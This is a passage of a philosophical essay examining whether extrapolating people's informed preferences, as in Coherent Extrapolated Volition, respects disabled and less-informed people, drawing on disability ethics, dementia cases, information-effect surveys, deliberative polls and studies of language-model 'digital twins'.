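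Rosati imagined a woman protesting that her fully informed self was not really her. Sinclair makes the same protest in real life, about a change that many parents hoped for.

Sinclair's claim that autism affects everything about a person is not quite enough to show that a cure would put a different child in the first one's place. A first language also affects much of a person's thinking, but a woman who emigrated at three and forgot hers did not stop existing. Sinclair gives good reason to think that the cured child would be qualitatively very different from the autistic one, but not that she would be a different individual. Still, a child might take little comfort in being told that she would survive the cure but lose all her present ways of feeling and thinking.

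Sinclair writes that an autistic child may learn to talk, go to college, drive a car and have a career, but will still not relate to their parents as other children do. Another may never speak and may need care for life. Sinclair asks for strong support for both, and so is not objecting to learning or defending low capacity as such. Sinclair distinguishes gaining abilities as an autistic person from becoming someone who isn't autistic. The dam example gives each person's capacity as a single number, which can't represent this kind of difference if Sinclair is right. Raising an autistic person to 1.0 on a scale designed around other people's conversation might mean replacing one kind of mind with another.

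The scale may also be unfair. A parent approaches a child in the usual ways, gets no response they recognize, and concludes that nobody can reach the child. Sinclair compares this to starting an intimate conversation with someone who doesn't know your language. Both people are failing to communicate, so some of what looks like the child's inability is the parent's. Autistic people who manage to live among others have spent their lives translating.

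### What people know from living with a disability

Even if a person would remain the same individual after a change, they might lose something worth keeping. Barnes (2009) makes this case for physical disability in *Disability, Minority, and Difference*. She distinguishes local quality of life, which concerns one area of life at one time, from overall quality of life. A disability lowers local quality of life by making some things harder, but it doesn't necessarily lower overall quality of life, because it may improve other areas. Barnes points out that being gay also makes life harder in some ways, but few people would conclude that gay people are generally worse off than straight people. Many gay people greatly enjoy being gay, while others find it a burden.

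One person she cites is Rebecca Atkinson, a writer who was slowly going blind from a disease. When Atkinson considered the possibility of a cure, she was inclined to refuse it. As her sight failed, she had begun to notice smells and to sense people she couldn't see. Another is the lawyer Harriet McBryde Johnson, who described the sensual pleasure of speeding through muggy streets in a power wheelchair and wrote that disabled people have some pleasures "peculiarly our own."

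This matters for group decisions as well as for the people concerned. A committee designing a railway station would learn things from Atkinson that its sighted members have had no reason to notice. Replacing her with a sighted version of herself might make it easier for the committee to read plans, but it might also lose her knowledge of how the station sounds. A defender of CEV could say that the improved Atkinson would still have this knowledge, because she would know everything about blindness. But Rosati's doubt that an adviser could fully appreciate very different lives applies here too.

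In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* (2016), Barnes defends the mere-difference view, on which disability makes a person different but doesn't by itself make them worse off. Kahane and Savulescu had objected that this view would make it acceptable to cause disabilities. Part of her answer is that majorities have often dismissed what minorities reported about their own lives, as they did with gay people in the 1950s, and that these dismissals have often been mistaken and done serious harm. She adds that people without disabilities are poor at predicting how satisfied disabled people are with their lives. She accepts that disabled people's testimony can be wrong, but she thinks it takes very good reasons to set it aside.

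Unlike Atkinson and Johnson, many people with severe intellectual disabilities cannot publish accounts of their own lives, and others have usually written the accounts for them. Carlson (2021), in *Why Does Intellectual Disability Matter to Philosophy?*, complains that philosophers often invoke "the severely cognitively disabled" as a marginal case in an argument about something else. The person described in such an argument need not resemble any real person. Carlson calls the underlying bias cognitive ableism, a prejudice in favor of the interests of people who have certain cognitive abilities and against those who seem to lack them.

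Carlson prefers to begin with particular people, such as Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay. Sesha can't reason or construct arguments, but she responds to music with joy she can at times hardly contain. Carlson thinks that people like Sesha can teach philosophers something about what makes a life go well, though they don't intend to. Playing or listening to music together may also reveal abilities in a person that nobody had noticed.

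Much of this evidence has to come from relatives and carers. In a 2008 talk, part of which appears in the University of Oregon's *Licia Carlson on moral authority*, Carlson said that they know the person best, but that philosophers who pride themselves on detachment may discount their reports because of that closeness. Carlson also warned against simply accepting a relative's account, since disabled people who campaign for themselves have reason to be wary of parents and professionals who speak for them, and some families are bad advocates.

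### One person chosen at random

If people with different abilities notice different things, making everyone alike removes one of the main reasons for consulting more than one of them. Rawls came close to this result in *A Theory of Justice*. He asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance," where nobody knows their own talents, social position or idea of a good life. The veil stops clever people from arguing for rules that favor the clever. It deals with unequal voice by removing knowledge, whereas CEV adds it. But Rawls saw that people behind the veil would have nothing to bargain about. They are equally rational and in the same situation, so an argument that convinces one will convince all, and one person chosen at random can represent everybody.

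The philosopher Seyla Benhabib argued in her 1980s essay *The Generalized and the Concrete Other* that Rawls's veil of ignorance removes the other people whose agreement he was seeking. To take another person's point of view, you need someone whose point of view differs from yours. The people behind the veil lack everything that could distinguish them from one another, so nobody else is there to agree or disagree. They can consider only what Benhabib called the "generalized other," who has the same rights and duties as oneself, and not the "concrete other," who has a particular history, needs and attachments.

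Leveling people up could produce the same result. In the dam example, Ben and Carla both gained *k* in support for each unit of added capacity. Suppose instead that Ben gains 1 per unit and Carla gains 1.75. When both reach Ana's level, Ben's support is 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = +0.6 and Carla's is −0.8 + 0.8 × 1.75 = +0.6, which is where Ana was from the start. The three have equal votes, but counting all three would give the same result as choosing one by lottery, or as asking Ana alone before anyone learned anything.

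Neither proposal has to end this way. Rawls used the veil only to choose basic principles, and people get their own talents and aims back when they live under those principles. CEV starts from actual people, whose improved versions may keep their different histories and go on disagreeing. But Yudkowsky was willing to give up that starting point as a last resort. If the programmers looked at the apparent result of extrapolating humanity's volition and refused to proceed, he thought they might extrapolate from "an idealized generic human" instead. Unless the programmers decided otherwise, that human would have no valley to defend and would be neither autistic nor blind.

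### Infants, brain damage and Alzheimer's disease in CEV

CEV's main version also requires deciding what counts as an acceptable human mind. Yudkowsky brings up infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease when he explains why the AI should extrapolate humanity together instead of giving each individual their own wish. If the AI extrapolated each of these people alone, it might find that they lacked the moral and social complexity to want to be rescued, at least in the sense that the other 95 percent of humanity would give to "rescue."

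A baby's genes and parents are preparing her to become an adult, but at six months she does not have that aim herself. An AI that took individual wishes too literally might turn her into what Yudkowsky calls an "autistic" super-infant instead of letting her become human. He seems to mean a mind closed off from other people, the picture of autism that Sinclair was trying to correct.

Yudkowsky calls this a fundamental moral question with no obvious answer and imagines several possible ones. A thirty-second-century civilization might think such minds should go their own way. People who care very strongly about individual rights might want to give infants and autistic people private universes. Or humanity might define a range of satisfactory starting states and require any mind outside it to grow into one, as a six-year-old might have to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding where to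 go next. Yudkowsky thinks diverting infants from becoming human would take a philosophy much too far, but he leaves the decision to the majority of extrapolated volitions, which can correct him if he is wrong.

He has a good reason for starting with a collective procedure. People who decide together can later choose to let everyone go their own way, but separate individual procedures would provide no way to rewrite the rules that govern how they interact. An individual procedure isn't neutral either, because considering only the infant's own wishes would already amount to a decision to leave her as she is.

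Still, the least capable people don't start on the same terms as everyone else. When the AI extrapolates Ana, it starts from her own mind. If the majority adopts a required starting state, a person outside the permitted range has to start from a mind that others chose for her. Those others started from their own minds, and nobody asked whether these were satisfactory. She may eventually get an equal vote, but only after everyone else has decided how she must change before she can use it.

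The main safeguard is a "Last Judge," someone who might look at the predicted outcome and could stop the AI but not adjust it. Yudkowsky imagines the judge seeing weeping, bereft parents and having to decide whether they are a reason to stop the AI. This would not have reassured Sinclair, because parents may be grieving for the child they expected, and the judge couldn't tell from their grief whether the actual child had lost anything.

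Yudkowsky groups together three kinds of people who may need different answers. Infants normally grow up, and hardly anyone objects to helping them do so. People with Alzheimer's disease once had views about how they wanted to live, which others can consult. Adults who have had a severe intellectual disability since birth have no such earlier views and have already grown up. Requiring them to grow into something else is much closer to what Sinclair feared.

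### Whether enhancement would benefit the person who receives it

In *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, McMahan argues that she would gain surprisingly little from such a change. He is writing about human beings whose psychological capacities have, since birth, been no higher than those of animals such as chimpanzees. Kittay doubts that we can say with any certainty that such people exist. Carlson finds it dehumanizing to use disabled people to make points about animals. McMahan accepts that someone who clearly appreciates music may not belong in the group he describes, so Sesha may fall outside it.

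On some theories of identity, a genetic therapy that gave such an adult ordinary capacities would end her existence and leave someone else in her body. McMahan thinks that she would survive and that the therapy would greatly improve her life as a whole, but he sees little reason to give it to her for her own sake.

In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), McMahan argues that the strength of your present interest in a future good depends partly on how good it would be and partly on how closely your mind now is connected with the mind that will enjoy it. He calls such interests "time-relative." When a mind with very low capacities develops high ones, the connection between the earlier and later minds is necessarily weak.

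McMahan gives no numbers, but we can illustrate the idea with invented ones. Suppose the therapy would add 100 units of well-being to the woman's life, and her connection with her later self would be 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying the two gives her a present interest of 5 in the therapy. Music sessions that would add only 8 units, with a connection of 0.9, give her a present interest of 7.2. On these figures, her present interest in the music is stronger, even though the therapy would make her life as a whole much better.

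McMahan developed this reasoning partly to explain why abortion is less serious than killing an adult. A fetus is only weakly connected with the adult it would become, so its interest in living is weak, and its interest in enhancement must be weak for the same reason. He considers the objection that the adult will later have much stronger interests, which failing to enhance the fetus would frustrate. This is true of most injuries before birth. If an injury leaves a fetus without the use of its legs, the adult will have a strong interest in walking. But someone who remains radically limited never has a close connection with an enhanced version of herself, so her interest in enhancement never becomes strong.

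McMahan finds this highly counterintuitive, and he still thinks there is a strong "impersonal" reason for enhancement, one that doesn't depend on its being better for anyone in particular. Suppose a couple can have a cognitively limited child now, or wait a few months and have a different child without that limitation. Most people think the couple has a strong reason to wait, although waiting benefits neither child. McMahan thinks the main reason to enhance an existing person is similar, because a better life will be lived instead of a worse one. He leaves open why this reason wouldn't also apply to enhancing animals.

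If he is right, Sinclair's complaint has force even though the individual survives. Supporters of extrapolation said they wanted to serve the person as she is. But improving someone with very low capacities would mostly serve the aim of having better lives in the world, and choosing to do so would be much like choosing another person in her place.

The argument is weaker if the change is slow. A child also goes from very low capacities to high ones, but each year she is closely connected with the girl she was the year before. A therapy that took eighteen years might therefore serve a strong interest of the woman's at every step, even if she had little interest at the start in the final result.

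Carla is far above the level McMahan has in mind, so his discount would hardly affect an ordinary education. But the discount grows with the size of the change. McMahan imagines "supra-persons," whose capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. If the ceiling for CEV is the AI's level, as it is on Arbital's account, the improved Ana may be a supra-person. Ana would then have almost as little interest in becoming her as the woman in McMahan's example has in the therapy. CEV would only predict the change, so Ana would not directly lose anything. But if she has little stake in her improved self's life, it is hard to see why that self's wishes should have much authority over what happens to her now.

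### Dementia and the authority of earlier values

McMahan observes that dementia, in which capacity falls, produces the same kind of discontinuity. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, published in the *Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy* (2024), the philosopher Andrew Franklin-Hall describes Mr. Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease and lives fairly contentedly in a care home. He walks around the common areas half undressed and has little privacy. He doesn't mind, but he used to regard propriety and privacy as essential to dignity, and his children are upset.

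The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would give weight to what Mr. Amato used to think. People have experiential interests in feeling pleasure and avoiding distress, and what Dworkin called critical interests in their lives going well by standards they accept, such as being a good parent or achieving something worthwhile. When someone can no longer form a view of their life as a whole, Dworkin looks to the view they held when they could. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he applied this to Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had found remarkably happy. Dworkin supposed that she had earlier signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness, and argued that others should respect it.

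The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser looks to the patient's present interests, which she thinks depend on the patient's present capacities. Dignity and privacy may be part of the well-being of most competent adults, but she calls it "nonsense" to claim that they affect many people with severe mental impairments. In her view, Mr. Amato's children should ask whether he is comfortable and enjoys his days, and Margo's doctors should treat an illness that would cut short a life she enjoys.

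Dresser protects the person as they now are, and Dworkin's reasoning also supports the actual Carla, although he can seem to favor idealization because he lets a more capable self overrule a less capable one. The earlier Mr. Amato has authority partly because he lived by his values for decades, whereas Carla's improved self has never lived by any values. Dworkin also held that nothing makes a person's life better in itself unless that person endorses it at some level, and he gave priority to a person's current convictions for as long as they have a view of their life as a whole, as Carla does. The dispute between Dworkin and Dresser matters more for people who have lost such a view. It matters less for someone like Sesha, who may never have had one, because there are no earlier convictions to weigh against what she enjoys now.

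The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between these. She argues that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease can still value things, even if they can't assess their lives as a whole. They can partly explain why something is worthwhile, and they may feel pride or shame about it. Jaworska thinks this is enough for their present values to determine what is best for them, as they would for anyone else who had changed.

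Franklin-Hall prefers to consider one value at a time. In his example, Ms. Bell used to think it very important to keep heirlooms in the family, but now she happily gives them to neighbors. If she still understands why she wanted to keep them, she has changed her mind, and her children should accept it. If she can no longer understand this, she hasn't revised the old value, and it still has some bearing on her interests. The same test could apply when capacity rises. If an improved Carla understood exactly why she had loved the river and still favored the dam, she would have a fair claim to have changed her mind. If living so many other lives had left her unable to see what anyone found in a river, we should say she had lost the value rather than revised it.

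### Limits that people would gladly lose

Many limits on ability are simply losses. Few people value chronic pain or an inability to read, and someone who couldn't follow the engineer's report would usually be glad to learn how. Barnes agrees that some disabled people want to be non-disabled, and thinks some would want this even in a more just world. She sees nothing wrong with looking for treatments for them. In her earlier article, she also grants that no amount of social awareness would fully relieve a person in chronic pain.

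McMahan goes further about severe cognitive limitation, asking us to imagine the best possible environment for someone who has it, without regard to cost or technology. He argues that even there the person could not have some of the most important goods, including knowledge, difficult achievements and relationships that depend on deep mutual understanding. Most of us wouldn't exchange our lives for any length of contented life without these goods. This argument is persuasive unless pleasure is the only thing that makes a life good. It is consistent with his doubts about enhancement, because a person can lack great goods and still have little stake in becoming someone able to enjoy them.

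The dispute about physical disability is more evenly balanced. *What is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?* gives Barnes's opponents a modest thesis, that a person is likely to be worse off, all things considered, with a disability than without one. Happy disabled people don't refute this, just as healthy smokers don't refute the claim that smoking is dangerous. Andrić and Wündisch (2015), in *Is it Bad to Be Disabled?*, maintain that Barnes hasn't escaped the objection about causing disability. She answers that becoming disabled can seriously harm a person even if being disabled does not, because it may disrupt the life they have already built. That seems plausible for an adult who loses an arm. It also gives Carla a reason to object to being remade, however good her life would be afterward.

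Disabled people may be content only because they have settled for what was available to them, as people who adapt to oppression do. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that neither of the usual accounts of such "adaptive preferences" supports a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their own lives. Some of them may, but to find out we would need to look at how each person came to hold their view. Atkinson had been able to see, so she could compare both conditions. A person blind from birth can say that her life is good but has less evidence of how it compares with a sighted life, and people who have always been able to see are no better placed to make the comparison.

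According to Begon, people who call a preference adaptive may mean that it is irrational and a poor guide to the person's interests, or only that it is a poor guide to what society owes them. Suppose Carla left school at twelve and says she has never missed it. Her contentment doesn't excuse the government from offering her an education, and the government can make the offer without calling her irrational. She can refuse it, or she can accept it and may find that she cares less about the river.

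Sesha can neither accept nor refuse such an offer. If a therapy like McMahan's became available, her family and doctors would have to decide for her, as trustees. They could learn a good deal about her present life from watching her listen to music, but very little about whether she would want to exchange that life for another.

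## How far people's views move when they know more

The dam example assumed a value for *k*, the amount by which each added unit of capacity raises a person's support. If the real value is close to zero, people could learn a great deal without changing their views much, and the conflict between giving them an equal voice and respecting who they are would mostly disappear. Political scientists have studied a version of this question for decades by comparing what people know about politics with what they think about public policy. More recently, researchers have tested language models built to imitate particular people.

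### A changed opinion or a changed value

In *The case for modelled democracy*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) imagines a voter choosing between two economic policies that are identical except that one greatly reduces immigration. She thinks immigration damages the economy, so she chooses the policy that reduces immigration. Then she learns that immigration tends to help the economy, and she switches to the other policy. She still wants prosperity and has only changed her mind about how to achieve it.

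Suppose a second voter initially made the same choice because he likes his town as it is and doesn't want newcomers there. The economic fact gives him no reason to switch. If he takes a long course on migration, comes to care about the people who want to move in, and ends up favoring immigration, one of his values has changed. A survey on whether immigration should fall would record the same change in both voters' answers.

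Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that a person's real political preferences are the ones they would have if informed, and he argues for this from regret. The first voter will be more troubled by her own earlier choice than by a stranger's identical choice, and he thinks the best explanation is that she acted against what she really preferred. This explanation is persuasive in her case, but the second voter may regret his old attitude just as deeply, as converts often do, even though he really did want what he chose.

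Questioning people before they learn anything would tell us more than the percentages for and against a policy, which make up most of the evidence. We could ask both voters what they would want if immigration turned out to be good for the economy. If the first says she would drop her opposition, her later switch follows a judgment she had already made. If the second says he would still want fewer immigrants but later changes his mind, something other than the economic fact must have moved him. This test could mislead too, because people are not always good at predicting their own reactions.

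### Estimating opinion at full information

The political scientist Scott Althaus set out the best-known method in his 2003 book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*. "Enlightened preferences" are the opinions that a statistical model predicts people would express if they knew as much about politics as the best-informed respondents. Althaus worked with the American National Election Studies, a long series of national surveys that includes those of 1988 and 1992. The method has four steps:

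1. Interviewers ask people for their opinions and their demographic traits, and give them a short political quiz. A question might ask who the Speaker of the House is or which party controls Congress.
2. The researcher fits a model that predicts support for a policy from quiz scores, demographic traits and the interactions between them. The interactions matter because knowledge may move different groups in different directions. Learning how a tax works might turn rich people against it and poor people in favor.
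3. The researcher raises everyone's quiz score to the maximum, leaves their other traits alone, and calculates each person's predicted support again.
4. The average of these predictions is the enlightened preference of the whole group. The difference between it and the support people actually reported is the information effect.

For a yes-or-no question, with a single demographic trait, the model in the second step is:

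*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* + *bK* + *cD* + *dKD*))

Here *p* is the probability that a person supports the policy, *K* is their quiz score from 0 to 1, and *D* is the trait. The survey data determine *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and *d* measures the interaction. A real model has a *c* and a *d* for every trait. The third step replaces *K* with 1, so the part in parentheses becomes *a* + *b* + (*c* + *d*)*D*.

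We can apply this to the dam with invented numbers. Let *D* be 1 for people who live in the valley and 0 for everyone else, and suppose a large survey gives *a* = 0, *b* = 1, *c* = −2 and *d* = 1.

| | Lives in the valley | Quiz score | Predicted support now | Predicted support at full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | 1.0 | 73% | 73% |
| Ben | No | 0.6 | 65% | 73% |
| Carla | Yes | 0.2 | 17% | 50% |
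| Average | | | 51% | 65% |

The information effect is 14 percentage points, and most of it comes from Carla.

Ahlstrom-Vij reports that Althaus found an average shift of 12.8 points in individual opinion but 6.5 points in collective opinion. The collective shift was smaller because individual shifts in opposite directions partly canceled out. It was still often large enough to change which side had a majority or plurality. With full information, the public became less conservative on social issues, the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on morality and the proper limits of government.

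High-school dropouts, poor people and people in rural areas moved most, while college graduates, affluent people and people in cities and suburbs moved least. So the procedure generally makes the largest changes to the views of the people leveling was meant to help. This doesn't show that they respond more strongly to each new fact, because they usually start with lower scores and the model has to raise their scores further to reach the maximum. But the total movement determines how much of Carla's original opinion is left.

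These shifts are small compared with the effect a change of wording can have. *Many Americans hold contradictory opinions on the same policies* (Morris, 2026) describes a survey in which 76 percent of Americans supported a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants and 45 percent supported "amnesty" for essentially the same people. Support differed by 31 points, although nobody learned anything between the two questions. Someone who wants to protect people's present views from improvement would first have to decide which of these answers is their present view.

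### Borrowing the opinions of similar people

Carla's 50 percent in the table comes from the answers of valley residents with high quiz scores, not from her own views, because the model uses only her traits and her score. It would assign the same informed opinion to two women in the valley with the same traits, even if one had campaigned for the river for ten years and the other was hoping for a job on the construction crew. Their actual answers affect the result only as two among the hundreds or thousands from which the researcher estimated the coefficients.

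The method would still work well enough for groups if informed and uninformed people in each category differed only in what they knew, but this is doubtful. Someone who left school at twelve and can name the Speaker of the House has probably had an unusual life, and whatever led her to follow politics may also have shaped her opinions. People who do well on political quizzes also tend to have larger vocabularies and know more about other subjects, such as sports and geography. Raising a quiz score to the maximum therefore changes both information and ability, in unknown proportions.

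The size of the shifts on moral questions adds to the doubt. Althaus found an average individual effect of 14.6 points on abortion, more than the 13.8 on health care. Facts about insurance might change someone's mind about health policy, but it is harder to see how knowing which party controls Congress would change their view of abortion. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that people who know obscure political facts usually know a great deal else that is directly relevant. He adds that holding income and race constant preserves what people have learned from living with hunger or racism. This defense is reasonable for questions about taxes or insurance, but on abortion, quiz scores may reflect the influence of informed people's social circles.

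The result also depends on which traits the researcher holds constant. Ahlstrom-Vij recommends holding some constant but not all, because a model that held nothing constant would predict the views of an average informed person rather than yours, while one that held all your attitudes constant would rule out any effect of knowledge from the start. Using data from the 2017 British Election Study, in which 49.4 percent of the voters in the sample reported having voted to remain in the European Union, he estimated how they would have voted with full information. With only demographic traits held constant, estimated support for Remain was 55.7 percent. It was 54.5 percent when he also held party identity and union membership constant, and 51.9 percent when he added a measure of authoritarian attitudes.

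Ahlstrom-Vij emphasizes that knowledge shifts support toward Remain in all three models, but the effect falls from 6.3 points to 2.5 as more of each voter's outlook is held fixed. He prefers to leave authoritarianism out of the traits held fixed because a person may be born with an authoritarian disposition that develops only in some environments, and becoming informed early could keep it from developing. Someone else might say that a voter's respect for order is as much a part of him as his religion. So anyone measuring how far knowledge would move Carla's views first has to decide which of her traits are part of who she is.

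Sekhon, in *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, makes a more basic objection. Even if a single survey shows that informed and uninformed people vote differently, we can't learn from it how an uninformed voter would have voted if she had known more, unless we make very strong assumptions. He therefore used surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly during a campaign. Among people who were similar at the start, he compared the votes of those who then became better informed with the votes of those who didn't. In the United States, the two groups differed in how they intended to vote in September, but the difference had disappeared by election day, whereas in Mexico in 2000 it persisted.

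Sekhon's explanation is that parties, interest groups and polls in established democracies give poorly informed people enough cues to vote as their better-informed neighbors do. This is some evidence that *k* is small for voting. However, people can learn only a limited amount in one campaign, and choosing between two candidates is a crude way of expressing an opinion. A voter might change her mind about welfare and abortion and still support the same party, though she has more alternatives in a country with more parties. In other simulations that Ahlstrom-Vij reviews, full information would probably have changed the results of two of six Swedish elections, one of six Canadian elections and none of six American presidential elections.

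None of these methods measures fundamental values directly. Althaus's model holds religion and party constant because they stand in for a person's deeper commitments, so it can't show whether Carla's studies would have led her to leave her church. Nor can we tell from a predicted shift whether the informed person would have new goals or a better way to pursue the ones they already had.

### Government by simulated opinion

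Some philosophers would nevertheless have governments act on such estimates. The American philosopher Jason Brennan argued in 2011 that citizens have a right not to be subject to high-stakes decisions made by incompetent people, and he proposed restricting the vote to those who could show they were competent. In his book *Against Democracy* (2016), he briefly described an alternative, "government by simulated oracle," which would act on a simulation of what the public would want if it were informed. He classed it as a form of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable.

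Ahlstrom-Vij developed the idea in more detail but rejects the label. Under his proposal, which he calls modelled democracy, every adult gives a long interview about their political preferences and takes a political quiz instead of casting a ballot. A simulation then estimates what the whole public would prefer if it were informed, and those preferences decide the election. Like CEV, the proposal corrects everyone's preferences without disenfranchising anyone.

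The philosopher David Estlund raised a difficulty for earlier proposals to give educated people more power. Educated people may share biases that come from being wealthy, white or otherwise privileged, and a reasonable citizen could worry that these outweigh the benefits of education. Controlling for wealth and race doesn't fully remove the worry, since education may come with other biases that nobody has thought of. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that if a critic can name a missing factor, researchers should add it to the model, and that a critic who can't name one is in effect demanding certainty, which no electoral system could provide.

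Ahlstrom-Vij is right that a bare possibility of bias is not a good reason to reject a voting system, but there are more specific reasons to doubt the simulations. Sekhon's results give a reason to suspect that differences between informed and uninformed people are not all due to information, even if nobody can say which variable is missing. And in the referendum example, choosing among three models that Ahlstrom-Vij considers reasonable moves the result by 3.8 points, the same as the actual gap between Leave and Remain. He suggests averaging the models, but somebody still has to choose which ones to include.

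The proposal is also meant to make people feel heard. Ahlstrom-Vij cites research suggesting that people accept decisions they dislike if they believe someone has listened to them, and a long interview does involve more listening than a ballot. But Carla might feel more respected by an ordinary vote, because she would explain at length in the interview why she opposes the dam, and the model would then count her as half in favor of it.

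Ahlstrom-Vij doesn't want to simulate people's preferences about marriage or careers, because those choices mainly concern the person who makes them, while a vote affects everybody. This limit is sensible, but it gives less protection to someone whose valley is the subject of the vote.

### What people think after a weekend of discussion

Deliberative polls avoid the borrowing problem because they measure the same people's views before and after they learn about an issue. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, began developing them in the late 1980s. Organizers survey a representative sample of the public and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants then discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question competing experts, and take the survey again. Usually a control group answers both surveys without the briefing or discussion.

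The best-known American example is America in One Room, which brought 523 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019. Helena's *America in One Room*, a summary by one of the organizers, lists a control group of 844. Bzdek (2026) reports in *Can deliberation save democracy?* that Republicans' support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79 to 40 percent. Democrats' support for a government bond for every newborn child fell from 62 to 21 percent. The parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most sharply.

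These changes are several times the size of Althaus's average effects, though they are among the most dramatic that the event produced. Fishkin explains them mostly as changes in beliefs about means. Many Republicans had worried that undocumented immigrants paid no taxes and committed crimes, and they learned that these immigrants pay sales and Social Security taxes and have low crime rates. Democrats learned how much the bonds would cost. If this learning explains all of the change, most participants resembled the voter who cared about prosperity all along. But they had also spent a long weekend talking with people very different from those they usually talk to. Some Republicans may have begun to care more about immigrants, and the percentages would be the same either way.

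Results from much larger samples are less dramatic. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analyzed two online deliberative polls that Stanford researchers ran with Meta. The first, in 2022, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries and covered rules for the metaverse, Meta's planned virtual world. The second, in 2023, had 1,529 participants in four countries and covered generative AI. Both had large, randomly assigned control groups.

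Besides comparing averages, Goyal and colleagues measured how much deliberation changed the order of participants when ranked by their support for a proposal. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of people who keep their order minus the share who swap. It is 1 if no pair swaps and 0 if as many pairs swap as don't. On a typical question in 2022, τ was 0.248 among participants and 0.296 in the control group, which answered the same survey twice without deliberating. This means about 38 percent of pairs swapped among participants, compared with 35 percent in the control group. In 2023 the figures were about 34 and 31 percent.

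Deliberation therefore had a consistent effect, since τ was lower among participants on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023. But most of the reshuffling happened without any briefing or discussion. When people have hardly thought about a subject, their first answer is partly a guess and may contain little that needs preserving. Carla's feeling about a river she has lived beside all her life is probably much more stable than most people's opinions on the metaverse.

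The participants also didn't all come to think alike. In 2022, disagreement increased on 28 of the 71 questions, compared with two in the control group, where the increases were slight. In 2023, it increased on four of 44. This is mildly reassuring if the fear is that bringing people up to the same level would make them so alike that any one member could speak for the whole group, although a single weekend can do very little to equalize people's capacities.

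Goyal and colleagues also examined what changed people's views, using transcripts of a 2021 event for American students. They had a language model rate 6,232 statements for whether each supported the proposal under discussion, gave examples or anecdotes, and contained anything new. Groups whose members expressed more support moved further toward the proposal, and this was true even of members who had said nothing about it. The relationship was stronger where people gave more examples and anecdotes, but new ideas made no detectable difference. The researchers warn that this doesn't establish causes, because the briefing materials may have changed people's minds and, as a result, what they said. Still, novelty should have mattered more if new information were the main reason views changed during the discussions, so some of what looks like learning may be ordinary social influence.

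A little more thought on its own seems to have little effect. Blumenau had some respondents in a British survey give reasons before stating their opinions on six political issues. This had very limited effects on how consistent, stable or polarized their opinions were. The respondents spent only a few minutes giving reasons, while Yudkowsky had in mind a year of thought, but the result suggests that asking people to reflect can't replace new information or other people.

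Althaus thought that even a deliberative poll was too short, because being informed includes habits of thought and background knowledge that take more than a couple of days to acquire. Still, the two methods agreed when Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and Collective Preferences*, applied both to the same sample. By either method, political awareness strongly affected what individuals preferred, though many of the individual changes canceled out across the sample.

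The agreement may not hold for every kind of learning. According to research that Ahlstrom-Vij cites, people who become informed in the ordinary way, by following politics, tend to divide more sharply along party lines. At America in One Room, members of the two parties moved toward each other. Both groups knew more than most of the public, but one had learned from politicians and commentators and the other from balanced briefings and conversation with opponents. There may be no single *k* for Carla, only a different one for each way of teaching her. (The amount she can absorb matters too. In American surveys, following more political news tends to go with more consistent opinions among people with large vocabularies and less consistent ones among people with small vocabularies.)

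A deliberative poll measures how real people respond to a few days of one such education. It can't show whether they would hold the same fundamental values after ten years of it.

### Language models that imitate particular people

A digital twin is a language model given information about a particular person and used to predict how that person would answer new questions. One public data set, Twin-2K-500, was designed for building such twins and contains more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. In principle, twins avoid the worst feature of Althaus's method. The campaigner and the woman who wants a construction job would have different twins, even if they had the same age, income and schooling, because they had given different answers.

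Extrapolation would need to start from something like a digital twin of a person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a large preregistered study, compared twins' answers with those of the people they imitated in many areas. The twins tended to be "hyper-rational," giving answers that reflected more knowledge and better reasoning than those people had. Their answers also leaned in characteristic ways, appearing both "pro-human" and "pro-technology." The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

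A twin may idealize Carla by accident. The builders wanted a copy, but got something better informed, with a language model's opinions mixed in. This is a problem for those who want to consult people as they are, because they would receive the wishes of someone who had already changed. It is also a problem for those who want to improve people, because they would have difficulty telling how much of a change came from the simulated education and how much was in the twin from the start.

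Because twins represent some people more accurately than others, they recreate unequal voice. If twins represented Ana, Ben and Carla in a negotiation over the dam, each might have one vote and speak equally well. But Ana's twin would probably express Ana's views, while Carla's would be more likely to express views that aren't hers. Nobody would notice, since Carla's twin would not hesitate or struggle for words as she does.

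*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar result with psychological tests. Twins were fairly good at reproducing a person's overall pattern of answers, especially when they had detailed and relevant information about that person. They were much worse at imitating human judgment, and behaved more like *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational chooser of economic theory. The twins still made some human errors, particularly those that depend on language, such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than one part of it. The study suggests that developers may have trained ordinary mistakes out of the models by rewarding helpful, coherent and correct answers. It also notes that a twin has no body at risk and no pressure to decide.

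It may matter more that a twin has nothing at stake than that it doesn't make Carla's mistakes. Carla opposes the dam partly because she could lose her home, a loss the twin can describe but doesn't face. The twin's greater consistency can also mislead. If Carla sometimes thinks the jobs would be worth it and at other times can't bear the idea, a twin that always gives the same calm answer doesn't reflect her unresolved conflict.

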